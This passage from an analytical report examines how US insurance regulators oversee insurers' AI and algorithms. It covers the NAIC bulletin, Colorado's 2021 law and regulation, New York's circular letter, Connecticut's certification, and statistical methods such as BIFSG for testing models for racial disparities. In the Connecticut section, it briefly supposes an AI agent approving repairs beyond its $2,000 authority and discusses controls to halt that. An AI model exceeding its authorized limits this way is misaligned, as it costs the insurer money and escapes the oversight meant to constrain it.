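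The department's weakest claim is that existing standards forbid inaccurate decisions. The bulletin describes those standards as requiring, at a minimum, that insurers' decisions are not "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory." Trade practices statutes clearly ban unfair discrimination, but they do not generally make every inaccurate decision an offense, so an insurer accused only of inaccuracy could argue that the commissioner had added to the law.

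Most insurers have good reason to write the program anyway. It costs less than a dispute with a regulator who also reviews their rates and can examine their business, and the documents can help them defend a model. But the bulletin depends on the statutes behind it, so it is unclear whether it would count as a state "law" if federal law conflicted with it.

### The fight over "bias"

The NAIC circulated drafts in July and October 2023. By the committee's meeting on December 1, regulators had removed "bias" from the definitions, but the word still appeared in five places. *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) reports the argument that followed. Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, objected that regulators were encouraging insurers to test for bias and expecting them to document controls on it, although the laws the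 bulletin cites contain no such standard. Her colleague Erin Collins made the same point in *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text* (AM Best, 2023), where NAMIC urged regulators to keep to the existing three-part test for rates.

Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, proposed replacing "bias" with "unfair discrimination" in all five places it appeared. The committee also considered "statistical bias." Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, preferred to delete the word because regulators did not agree on what it meant and might not foresee its effects. Birrane replied that the committee had worked closely with the NAIC's actuaries on precise terms and saw no need to define bias. The committee kept the text so that states could have the guidance sooner, with Iowa abstaining.

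NAMIC was right that bias is not the legal standard, but the bulletin relies on the word less than the objection suggests. Four of its five uses are in the phrase "bias analysis and minimization," in lists of data practices, and the fifth is in the sentence that encourages testing. None defines a violation, and the definition of an adverse consumer outcome refers only to existing law.

The bulletin does not define "bias", which leaves examiners and insurers without a way to settle whether a model is biased. In the earlier example, a credit-score model charged $530 and $670, and $40 of the difference came from race. An actuary could call that model unbiased because each class pays its average cost, while an examiner could call it biased because of the $40. Birnbaum's wording would have tied the tests to a legal term, but the parties dispute that term's meaning too.

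### Which states have adopted it

By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). Alaska was first, in February 2024, and 20 more jurisdictions followed that year. Iowa adopted it in November 2024 despite having abstained from the vote on it. Only Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Hawaii adopted it in 2025, and none did in the first four months of 2026.

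The NAIC lists four other states as having their own rules or guidance:

- Texas, with a bulletin from 2020;
- California, with a 2022 bulletin on allegations of racial bias and unfair discrimination;
- Colorado, with a binding regulation that took effect in November 2023;
- New York, with a circular letter from July 2024.

That leaves 22 states with neither, including Florida, Georgia and Ohio. California's insurance department will use its current survey of insurers and a public workshop on December 15 to decide whether it needs more safeguards or guidance, according to Insurance Journal.

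The NAIC counts both full and partial adoptions, and its map does not show whether a state's version contains every element. Connecticut made the best-known change by adding a certification that its insurers must file each year. The legal form also varies. Washington issued the text as a technical assistance advisory, Virginia as an administrative letter and Hawaii as a commissioner's memorandum.

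States can question insurers about AI without adopting the bulletin. Florida and Louisiana have not adopted it, but they are among the 12 states testing the NAIC's questionnaire for examiners. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes the questionnaire as a common way to gather evidence rather than a new law.

### Registering vendors

The bulletin deals with vendors only through the insurers that hire them, an approach that often fails when a vendor won't share its methods. Jason Lapham, the Colorado regulator who chairs the NAIC's working group on vendors, told colleagues in August 2025 that departments often have trouble getting information from vendors but rarely from insurers. Colorado's insurance department had asked a large vendor for customary information and received nothing. It then drafted a bulletin telling insurers they could no longer use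 the vendor, and the information soon arrived.

In December 2025 the working group published a draft framework that would have required vendors to register. Silverstein's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025) describes requests at that meeting for a registration that carried over from state to state, and worries about costs for small vendors. The group received 23 comment letters, many opposing mandatory registration, and by July 2026 it had rewritten the plan. The new draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is much narrower.

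| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Compulsory before insurers may use the product | Voluntary |
| Lines of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Uses | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Vendor's governance program | State approves it before registration | Vendor describes it in an NAIC registry |
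| Vendor withholds information | State may bar insurers from using the product | Same |

Minutes in the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) record several objections. Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association warned that vendors with few insurance customers would leave the market rather than comply. Others doubted that departments had legal authority over companies they do not license. Laura Panesso of Verisk, a large data and model vendor, estimated that there were hundreds and perhaps thousands of vendors, and feared that public filings could expose models that took years to build.

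Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, said in 2025 that if vendors filed every model, nobody would have time to review them all. New Hampshire and Nevada already let vendors file pricing models themselves, and insurers can refer to those models in their own filings. Both NAIC drafts let each state decide which models it wants to see.

Consumer advocates wanted mandatory registration and a wide scope. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook, a nonprofit, compared registration to the forms a vendor fills out for any new client. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute wanted to include claims, where consumers cannot see how insurers value damage. Their case is strongest in health insurance. Lapham himself said regulators had seen heavy use of vendors' models and automation in utilization review, the check on whether care is medically necessary. The July draft leaves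 health insurance for a later phase.

A voluntary registry may still work for pricing. A vendor that registers once could avoid answering the same questions from dozens of departments, and one that refuses would still face the threat that worked in Colorado. The draft is less convincing on legal compliance. It requires a senior leader at the vendor to attest each year that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them, but compliance often depends on how the insurer uses a score.

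Confidentiality also remains unsettled. Unlike the NAIC, state insurance departments are subject to state open-records laws, so the NAIC would share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that can keep it secret. Some states may need new statutes to qualify.

The working group heard comments on the July draft at its August 12 meeting, and the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records no vote to adopt it. The group scheduled another session for November 16, according to the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* page.

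### The debate over a model law

In 2025 the NAIC's working group on AI asked for comments on whether to write a binding model law. Insurers' trade groups mostly called the idea premature, and consumer advocates supported it. The group's report to the August 2026 meeting covers the examiners' questionnaire and AI governance but does not mention a draft law.

A statute could make the AIS Program a requirement with a penalty rather than an expectation, guarantee consumers a notice or an appeal, and give departments direct authority over vendors. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor and consumer advocate, complained in 2023 that more than three years after the NAIC adopted its AI principles, regulators were no closer to specific requirements that would protect consumers.

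Opponents answer that existing statutes already cover decisions made with AI, and that regulators should identify a gap before adding rules. They add that a model law would be slow, that legislatures could amend it, which might leave insurers with many different statutes instead of one fairly uniform bulletin, and that the technology changes. In March 2026, Connecticut's commissioner, Josh Hershman, asked PwC's experts whether rules should set specific limits on how far a model's performance may deviate. Blumenfeld replied that uniform limits are hard to apply across different uses, but that prescriptive rules may suit high-impact ones.

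The case for a statute is strongest for regulating vendors, because insurance departments cannot extend their authority to companies outside their statutes by reinterpreting those statutes. It is weaker for governance inside insurers, which departments can already examine. A model law that only repeated the bulletin would add a penalty for missing paperwork but little protection against a well-documented model that treats people unfairly.

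### Evidence on compliance

Little public evidence shows how many insurers have an AIS Program or whether the programs work. In 2025 the law firm Holland & Knight wrote on Mondaq that there did not yet appear to be significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin or issued their own guidance. This could equally mean that insurers comply or that few departments have checked.

Several features of the bulletin make evidence scarce. Insurers do not file their programs, so a department sees one only if it asks. Since an insurer can comply in other ways, a missing document does not prove a breach. Regulators would cite the underlying statute in any penalty, so a search for violations of the bulletin would probably miss cases where an algorithm caused harm.

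Regulators have also been slow to decide what to measure. Hilton (2026) reported in *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* that in spring 2026 the NAIC began discussing how states might put the bulletin into practice. Proposals included a four-level risk scale and "model cards," short standard summaries of how a system works, the data it uses and its risks. Participants said the work would require more staff and training.

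Some problems would not show up in such a summary. For example, presenters said an insurer's data may contain more speeding tickets from one community because police patrol it more heavily, and no mathematical check of the data alone would reveal that.

The 12-state test of the questionnaire began in March 2026 and was due to run through September. It should produce the first comparable answers from insurers, but most of the answers will stay private because regulators in the pilot promised confidentiality. Insurers had pressed for this, especially when a department asks questions outside a formal examination.

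## Stricter rules in Colorado, New York and Connecticut

The NAIC bulletin lets each insurer choose its own tests and relies on older statutes for its legal force. Colorado has a stricter law, passed in 2021, that is aimed at insurers' algorithms. New York's regulator has since set out the order in which an insurer should test a model for discrimination, and Connecticut requires insurers domiciled there to certify their compliance every year.

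### Colorado's 2021 law

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models that run on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. The ban covers marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims and health insurers' reviews of care, but not most commercial insurance. The bill is separate from the state's AI law, which covers many industries.

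The 2021 act defines unfair discrimination by its effects. It includes any use of external data or a model for which all of these are true:

- the data or model correlates with a protected trait;
- its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait;
- the negative outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs.

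Intent plays no part, so an insurer that never recorded anyone's race can still break the law.

The last condition will decide most disputes, and the legislature did not define "reasonable." In the earlier credit-score example, drivers in group B paid $56 more on average than drivers in group A. The insurer would argue that claims more than justify this gap, since group B costs $140 more per driver. A critic would call $16 of it excessive, because the gap shrinks to $40 once the score no longer stands in for race. The text allows either comparison, so whoever writes the testing rule will largely decide which models pass.

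The act directs the commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance after meeting with interested parties. The rules must require an insurer to disclose which external data it uses and how, maintain a framework for finding unfair discrimination, and report what it found and did about it. An officer must attest that the framework is in place. Insurers do not have to prove that a model is fair before using it, and the commissioner must give them reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model.

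### Regulation 10-1-1

The Colorado Division of Insurance's rule took effect for life insurers in November 2023. In August 2025 the division extended it to private auto insurance and health benefit plans, effective October 15. The rule still does not cover home insurance, although the 2021 act does.

The duties apply only to insurers that use external data, which the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* defines as sources that supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors or establish "lifestyle indicators." Credit scores, social media habits, purchases, home ownership, education and court records count, as does any risk score built from them. The list includes telematics data for auto insurers and excludes medical records for health insurers. For life insurers, a person's occupation counts only if it is not directly related to the risk of illness or death.

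An auto insurer whose generalized linear model used only the driver's age and past accidents would probably have no duties under the regulation. The regulation would apply if the insurer added a vendor's credit score. The model's complexity does not matter, so a simple table of credit scores is covered, while a tree ensemble trained only on traditional factors may not be.

An insurer that is covered needs a governance framework with 14 components, most of which must exist in writing. Many resemble parts of the NAIC's AIS Program, such as board oversight and checks for model drift. Several are more specific:

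- The inventory must track versions of every external data source and model, with an explanation of each material change.
- Insurers must check that external data is credible, relevant and appropriate for its purpose.
- A customer who receives an adverse decision must get enough information to take "meaningful action," such as correcting a wrong record.
- The insurer must review the whole framework every year.

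Health insurers have an extra duty when external data or a model informs a decision, before or during treatment, to deny or modify a request for care. A health care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for that decision, but this is not required for approvals.

The insurer remains responsible when a vendor supplies the data or model, and it must produce whatever documents the division needs. The vendor may send them directly to the division without revealing its methods to the insurer. This could help in cases like that of the Colorado vendor that at first ignored the division's request.

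The deadlines depend on the line of insurance:

| | Life | Private auto and health plans |
|---|---|---|
| One-time progress report | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
| Framework available on request from | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| Compliance report | Every December 1 | Every July 1 |

The yearly compliance report cannot exceed ten pages. It must address the first 13 components and give the title and qualifications of the person responsible for each requirement. An officer signs it to attest that the insurer complies. An insurer that cannot attest must submit a corrective action plan instead. Insurers that use no external data file a signed statement saying so each year, and must file a report before they start using any.

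A company with dozens of models has little room to describe them in ten pages, so the division probably learns more from the reports about who is in charge than about how any model treats customers. The division can request the underlying documents. Penalties for noncompliance include fines, cease-and-desist orders and loss of a license.

### The missing testing rule

Colorado has not yet told insurers how to measure discrimination. Component 11 of the framework describes the insurer's quantitative testing, but only testing that follows the division's requirements. The division published a draft testing rule in September 2023. Two years later, the law firm Debevoise noted in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) that no update had followed.

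The division addressed the gap with Bulletin B-10.004, which it issued in October 2024 and reissued in amended form on June 10, 2026. Until the division adopts testing rules for a line of insurance, insurers in that line can omit the description of testing from their annual reports. This waiver has no end date, and the insurers' other duties still apply. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* notes that the division calls the bulletin interpretive guidance and not a binding norm. The reissue came three weeks before the first auto and health reports were due, so those insurers did not have to describe any testing.

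The gap also weakens the duty to fix discriminatory models. Under the 2025 text, insurers need controls to remedy unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division." The Division has not yet established any, so nothing triggers that duty. Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, wrote that the regulation mandates testing for racial discrimination while detailed guidance is still pending. Insurers must therefore have a system for testing but do not yet have a prescribed test to run.

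The regulation also covers fewer traits than the act. Insurers' frameworks must check for unfair discrimination "with respect to race," so they could miss a model that violates the 2021 act by disadvantaging people with disabilities.

The commissioner can still investigate an individual model under the act. Without an agreed testing method, though, the division would have to defend its choice of test in the same case where it accused the insurer of failing it.

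### New York's order of testing

New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. The letter applies to insurers in every line, including health, but only to underwriting and pricing. It covers both external data and AI systems, so it can apply to an AI model that uses no external data. A 2019 letter had dealt with external data in life insurance.

Before using either, an insurer should be able to show a sound actuarial basis for it, with a clear, statistically significant and rational relationship between each variable and the risk the insurer takes on. Reviewers apply a similar standard to pricing models in rate filings, but the department also applies it to underwriting, for which many states require no filing.

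The insurer should then assess whether its use of the data or model is unfairly discriminatory, in this order:

1. Check whether it produces disproportionate adverse effects on similarly situated customers or on a protected class. If not, the assessment can stop.
2. If it does, look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is none, change the use of the data or model and test again.
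3. If there is an explanation, search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still reasonably meet the insurer's business needs. If one exists, adopt it and test again.

The department expects insurers to do this before they start using a system, regularly afterwards and whenever they materially change it. It suggests statistical measures but lets insurers choose which to use and set the threshold at which an effect becomes disproportionate. Insurers test for effects on the protected classes whose members they can identify from data they have or can reasonably infer.

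In the credit-score example, the $56 gap between the groups could be large enough to take the insurer past the first step of New York's procedure. The insurer could explain the gap with its claims data, but it would then have to look for an alternative. The procedure would favor the corrected prices of $550 and $650, which would cut the gap to $40, though the insurer could object that it could not calculate them without estimating each driver's race. The procedure would not favor measuring traffic, which would widen the gap to $140, even though an actuary would prefer the more accurate prices.

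An insurer also cannot rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a product does not discriminate. It must understand the tools it buys, set standards for vendors and, where appropriate, secure the right to audit them. One outside commentator was most struck by the vendor duties and the detail of the testing in the January 2024 proposal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers*.

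New York expects insurers to tell customers more than Colorado does. In New York, an insurer that refuses or limits coverage, or charges a higher rate, must give the customer details of all the information behind the decision, including the source of each item. For example, a customer whose premium rises because of a vendor's score would learn which vendor supplied it. Colorado requires only enough information for the customer to act on, and Debevoise considers Colorado's rule more flexible.

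The letter is guidance on existing law. New York agencies make binding rules through a formal rulemaking procedure, which exempts interpretive statements because they have no legal effect of their own. As with the NAIC bulletin, the department could penalize an insurer only for breaching a statute, such as the Insurance Law's bans on unfairly discriminatory rates or on refusing coverage because of race. Skipping the search for alternatives would not itself break the law, but it would leave the insurer with less evidence to defend its model.

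### Connecticut's certification and its new proposal

In 2021 the Connecticut Insurance Department said it expected insurers to take active steps against proxy discrimination. It was already discussing pricing and underwriting models with its domestic insurers at yearly meetings. In April 2022 it issued a notice on insurers' use of big data, which came with an annual certification.

In February 2024, the Connecticut Insurance Department replaced that notice with *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), its version of the NAIC bulletin. The department kept a yearly certification, due each September 1. An insurer that says it complies through "alternative means" has to describe them, which makes it harder to claim compliance while doing nothing.

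The certification covers only domestic insurers, some of which are very large. The commissioner, Josh Hershman, names The Hartford, Travelers and Cigna among them. An insurer based elsewhere that sells in Connecticut should follow the rest of the bulletin but does not have to provide the certification.

In *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024), the law firm Day Pitney asked whether the change signaled a softer approach to data. In Law360's *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI*, the firm described the certification as the main departure from the NAIC text and the other differences as immaterial. Two of those other differences may matter, however. The NAIC encourages insurers to test for errors and bias, while Connecticut's department wrote that the AIS Program should specifically address such testing. The department also left out the NAIC's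 doubtful claim that existing law forbids inaccurate decisions.

In a July 2026 interview (Zinnia, *Break Some Dishes*, 2026), Hershman said the undefined word "testing" was confusing insurers. Some wanted to try AI but, on their lawyers' advice, held back because they did not know what a regulator would look for. Hershman was considering statistical methods that could show whether a model breaches Connecticut's existing statutes, for example by treating similar customers differently in pricing or handling claims unfairly. Hershman said an anomaly would not by itself prove a violation, and the department would ask the insurer for its business reasons.

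Less than five months later, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that the state had proposed continuing tests of AI in both areas. Insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. The proposal appears to be new, since the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Press Releases* for 2026 do not mention it up to November 12. As a proposal, it does not bind insurers.

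Both ideas build on the 2024 bulletin, in which the department already expects insurers to set limits on automation and to retest models "as necessary," though each insurer decides when that is. Continuing tests would reduce that discretion and would also cover claims, which New York's letter does not.

A duty to halt unauthorized actions suits AI agents better than pricing models. If an agent authorized to approve repairs up to $2,000 starts approving larger ones, a monthly accuracy test could catch the error only after the insurer had paid. A control can block the payment immediately, provided the insurer has defined what the agent is allowed to do.

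If Connecticut's insurance department adds the tests to its bulletin, insurers could still comply by other means. A regulation would make the tests mandatory, but a committee of legislators would have to approve it.

### How the three compare

| | Colorado | New York | Connecticut, under the 2024 bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Life, private auto and health plan insurers that use external data | Insurers in all lines, for underwriting and pricing | All licensed insurers, but only domestic ones certify |
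| What insurers test for | Unfair discrimination by race, once the division sets a method | Disproportionate effects on protected classes or similar customers | Errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination, by the insurer's own methods |
| Who sees the results | The division, in yearly reports once testing rules exist | The department, on request | The department, on request |
| After a bad result | The insurer must remedy it; sanctions are possible | The insurer looks for an explanation and an alternative, then changes the model if needed | The insurer corrects it; the department can act under existing statutes |
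| Legal force | Statute and regulation | Guidance on existing law | Guidance on existing law, with a yearly certification |

Colorado has the strongest legal tools but no working test. New York has the most detailed test, but insurers need not show the results to anyone outside the company unless the department asks. Customers and researchers see little in any of the three states. Colorado's regulation puts insurers' reports under the 2021 act's confidentiality provision, even though insurers submit them through SERFF, the system also used for rate filings.

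For an insurer that sells in all three states, New York's procedure is probably the practical standard for pricing and underwriting, because following it would produce most of the records Connecticut might request. It would not satisfy Colorado's rules, which also cover marketing and claims and require a report signed by an officer.

### Insurers' objections and the regulators' replies

The sharpest dispute over Colorado's testing draft is about how to determine applicants' race. Insurers generally do not collect this information, so the draft would have had life insurers estimate it from names and addresses with a method called BIFSG. Debevoise objected that this introduces significant error into the analysis. The division has not publicly chosen a replacement. Its 2025 regulation refers to testing without naming a method, which leaves room for one that insurers find more accurate but also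 postpones the decision.

Insurers may be right that these estimates are poor evidence about any one person. But the objection is weaker for a test that compares groups across thousands of policies and doesn't use the estimates to set prices. Unless insurers propose a better way to find out whether their models discriminate, the objection cannot justify having no test at all.

The division conceded several other points between its December 2024 draft and the final text. It dropped requirements for a documented evaluation of external data for bias and for a check that vendors' products were used as intended. The draft would also have required a clear explanation of how external data or a model had affected an adverse decision. The final version calls for useful information instead and lets insurers rely on their existing grievance and appeal procedures. Companies therefore don't need to set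 up a separate process, but a customer may learn that a record was wrong without learning how much it affected the price.

Not every change reduced the burden. The division restored the yearly review of the framework, which the draft would have replaced with a review after any material change or new use of external data. A fixed date is easier to enforce, but it could let an insurer introduce a new data source in January and not review its effect on the framework until December.

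Insurers argue more broadly that rating laws allow any price that matches expected cost. This argument is weaker in Colorado, where the legislature wrote its own definition of unfair discrimination. It is stronger against New York's letter, because the department took the search for a less discriminatory alternative from disparate-impact law and added it without a new statute. The department can reply that the Insurance Law already bans unfair discrimination and that insurers need some way to check for it. That reply supports testing better than it supports a duty to change a model whose prices reflect real differences in cost.

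Connecticut's insurers have complained mainly of uncertainty. In response, Hershman wants to define testing more clearly so that companies feel able to use AI, including for underwriting and claims. More precise rules could well do that, but they would also make it easier for the department to show that an insurer had failed to test.

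## Statistical tests for racial disparities

To test a pricing or underwriting model for racial disparities, an insurer needs to know its customers' race and have a standard for how large a gap matters. Insurers rarely record race, and regulators have not agreed on a standard. New York lets insurers choose their method, while Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers, still not adopted, prescribed one method and fixed thresholds. The arguments over that draft cover most of the problems any such test will face.

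### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Health researchers developed it in the late 2000s to study racial differences in care. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later used it to look for discrimination by auto lenders, who generally may not record a borrower's race. After the bureau's 2013 case against Ally Bank, which ended in an $80 million order, Republican staff of a House committee called the work "junk science."

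BISG starts with the surname. Census tables show what share of the people with a given surname belong to each racial group, and the method adjusts those shares for where the person lives. For someone with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the surname share, and P(g | r) is the fraction of group r that lives in area g. The denominator sums over every group, so the probabilities add up to 100%. The figures below are invented and leave out smaller groups.

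| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Residents of this neighborhood per 100,000 members of the group nationwide | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Product of the two rows | 0.60 | 2.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability (product divided by 3.50) | 17% | 80% | 3% |

The surname alone suggests that the person is White, but adding the neighborhood reverses that conclusion. If the neighborhood were home to 4 of every 100,000 White people, 1 of every 100,000 Black people and 1 of every 100,000 Hispanic people, a person with the same surname would be 86% likely to be White. The formula uses the fraction of each group that lives in the area, rather than the area's racial makeup, because the surname shares already account for differences in group size.

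BIFSG multiplies each product by one more term, the share of that group with the person's first name. If the first name in the example were twice as common among White people as among the other two groups, the person's probability of being Black would fall from 80% to 68%.

Both methods assume that, among people of the same race, a person's name is unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails for families, since relatives often share a surname and live near one another. The analyst also has to choose between using the probabilities directly and assigning each person to a single group, usually the most likely one. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, warned Colorado that this choice, and the choice between 2010 and 2020 census data, could change a test's conclusion.

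North Carolina asks voters to state their race when they register, so researchers can check the estimates. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, ran BIFSG on 1.85 million registered voters with driver's licenses. They found that 74% of the voters it labeled Black and 86% of those it labeled White had described themselves that way. But it labeled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as White.

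### Colorado's draft test

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* sets out four steps for life insurers that use external data, or models built on it, to decide whom to cover and at what price.

1. **Estimate race.** The insurer runs BIFSG on everyone who has applied since it began using external data and sorts them into four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White.
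2. **Compare approvals.** The insurer fits a logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with an indicator for each group other than White. It may control for policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays at death), age, gender and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate differs from that of White applicants with a p-value below 5%, and by at least five percentage points, the insurer goes to step 4.
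3. **Compare premiums.** A linear regression with the same indicators and controls looks for differences in the premium per $1,000 of face amount. The insurer goes to step 4 if a difference has a p-value below 5% and equals at least 5% of the average rate.
4. **Test the variables.** The insurer models the outcome that crossed the threshold twice, with all its external and traditional factors, first without the race indicators and then with them. If the coefficient on an external variable differs between the two models, that variable is unfairly discriminatory, and so is any model that uses it. The insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to fix the problem.

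Suppose the average rate is $2.00 a year per $1,000 of coverage, and the premium regression gives a coefficient of $0.08 for Black policyholders. That is 4% of the average, so the insurer can stop. If the coefficient is $0.12, which is 6% of the average or $60 a year on a $500,000 policy, the insurer goes on to step 4 if the result is statistically significant. Under the draft, insurers would have reported their first results on April 1, 2024.

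The screening steps do not control for the applicant's health, the main factor a life insurer considers. The Academy asked how the division had chosen its controls and suggested adding health history. The omission would matter less if insurers used the screen only to decide where to investigate further, since the models in step 4 include medical information.

But step 4 leaves little room for a good explanation. The coefficients in a regression depend on one another, so adding a variable usually changes the rest at least slightly, as the Academy pointed out. The draft sets no minimum size for the change. It also gives insurers no chance to show that a variable's effect matches real differences in mortality, although the 2021 act's definition of unfair discrimination depends on how far an outcome exceeds its reasonable correlation with losses and costs.

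### What the two regressions measure

The draft does not name the kinds of fairness it tests. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) matches steps 2 and 3 to conditional demographic parity and step 4 to a test for proxy discrimination.

Conditional demographic parity holds when members of two groups, a and b, who are alike on a list of permitted factors pay the same price on average:

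E[P | X = x, A = a] = E[P | X = x, A = b]

P is the price, X the permitted factors and A the person's group. In a regression of P on X and an indicator for group a, the coefficient on the indicator estimates the gap that remains after the controls. (The strict definition requires the whole range of prices to match, but regulators test averages.)

Proxy discrimination concerns one suspect variable, W. The analyst fits

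P = μ + φW + γX + error

P = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + error

and takes the difference φ − φ′. If the coefficient on W falls once race enters the model, W was carrying part of the effect of race. Ordinary regression algebra gives the size of the shift: it equals κ, the gap between the groups in the second model, times the amount by which membership in the group rises with W.

The $40 proxy effect in the earlier credit-score example is a shift of this kind. In that example, κ is the $100 cost difference between the groups, and group B's share of drivers is 0.4 higher among those with poor scores than among those with good scores.

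That calculation uses claims, but Colorado's draft uses premiums, and the same test on premiums gives a different answer. The insurer in the example charges $140 more for a poor score, whatever the driver's race. If an analyst regresses its prices on the score, the coefficient is $140. Adding race to the regression does not change the coefficient, because the score already explains every price exactly. The test therefore does not detect the $40 of the surcharge that comes from race.

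This weakness affects any shift test on prices. If the regression contains all the insurer's inputs in the right form, the coefficients cannot shift. If it only approximates the insurer's formula, they will shift for reasons that may have little to do with race, and under the draft any shift counts. The Federal Trade Commission avoided the problem in its 2007 study of credit-based auto scores by applying the comparison to claim costs. That would be harder for a life insurer, which may wait decades to learn how accurately it priced a policy.

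### The life insurers' counter-draft

In February 2024, the division said at a public meeting that it expected to publish a second draft in the "coming weeks," according to a law-firm report on Mondaq (2024). It did not publish one. In June, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade group, presented its own version.

The ACLI's text lets insurers use BISG, BIFSG or another approved method to infer race, and gives them more freedom to choose outcomes and control variables. The largest change, as Xin and colleagues describe it, is that the regression also controls for the output of the insurer's model. It therefore tests for racial differences among people to whom the model gave the same result.

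Such a test can catch an underwriter who turns down Black applicants and accepts White applicants with the same score, but not a score that is unfair. In the auto example, everyone with the same score pays the same price, so the measured gap is zero by construction. The 2021 act is about external data and the models that use it, so a test that takes the model's output as given does not examine what concerned the legislature most. The counter-draft would be more useful if it used deaths or claims as the outcome, because it would then show whether the model overstates or understates one group's risk.

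In July, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) liked the flexibility but asked what the central term, "model outcome," meant, noting that a model's output may already contain the control variables. It also doubted that Colorado alone would produce enough life insurance applications for statistically significant results, especially after an insurer separates them by product and type of underwriting.

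In September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants at a public meeting that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test in life insurance, because they depend on many things outside the models. That criticism also applies to step 3 of the division's draft. A test of approvals, or of the risk class an applicant receives, would reflect the model's output more directly.

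### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Errors in estimated race can bias a measured disparity as well as add noise. Suppose White drivers pay $500 on average and Black drivers pay $600. An insurer labels its customers with BIFSG, and 70% of those labeled Black and 10% of those labeled White are actually Black. The average for people labeled Black is 0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 500, or $570. For people labeled White it is 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 500, or $510. The insurer therefore measures a gap of $60 when the true gap is $100.

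With two groups, the measured gap equals the true gap times the difference between the two shares, here 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. These hypothetical shares are close to the real ones in North Carolina, where 74% of the people labeled Black and 11% of those labeled White were Black. With shares like these, a true premium gap of 7% would measure about 4%. That is below the 5% threshold in Colorado's draft, so the insurer would not have to do further testing.

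The calculation wrongly assumes that a mislabeled person pays what other members of their true group pay. Xin and colleagues assigned each North Carolina voter the average monthly premium that a price-comparison website listed for a driver of that age and gender in that zip code. All the listed premiums were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and minimum coverage on a 2017 Honda Accord. Black voters' assigned premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than White voters'.

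The researchers first isolated the effect of mixing by replacing every voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race, then comparing voters by estimated race. The gap fell to $1.71, as expected from the arithmetic above. When they used the actual premiums with estimated race, the gap rose to $3.42.

| Black–White gap in monthly premium | Reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
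| No controls | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Controls for age and gender | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Also controls for the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

The increase comes from the use of addresses in BIFSG. For example, two zip codes might have 100 drivers each. In one, 80 drivers are Black, 20 are White, and everyone pays $120. In the other, 20 are Black, 80 are White, and everyone pays $100. Black drivers pay $116 on average and White drivers $104, a gap of $12. If the method labeled everyone by the majority race in their zip code, 20% of the labels would be wrong, but the measured gap would grow to $20 because zip code would determine both the label and the price.

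BIFSG is less crude because it also uses names, but it is biased in the same direction. Across the 100 zip codes in the study, labeling errors grew as a zip code's racial makeup moved further from the state's. Even with controls for this difference and for local income, poverty and unemployment, the remaining errors were correlated with the part of the premium that reported race did not explain.

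An insurer cannot correct for this with one multiplier. In the same data, without controls, using estimated race overstated the gap for Black voters by 29% and understated the gap for Asian voters by 14%. Earlier studies of mortgage lending also found errors in both directions.

The North Carolina data probably exaggerate the upward push, because a voter's premium depended only on age, gender and zip code. Life insurers generally rely much less on address, so shrinkage may well dominate in life insurance. If so, Debevoise is right that BIFSG is inaccurate, but the inaccuracy would more often help a life insurer pass the test than cause it to fail.

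### Equivalence testing

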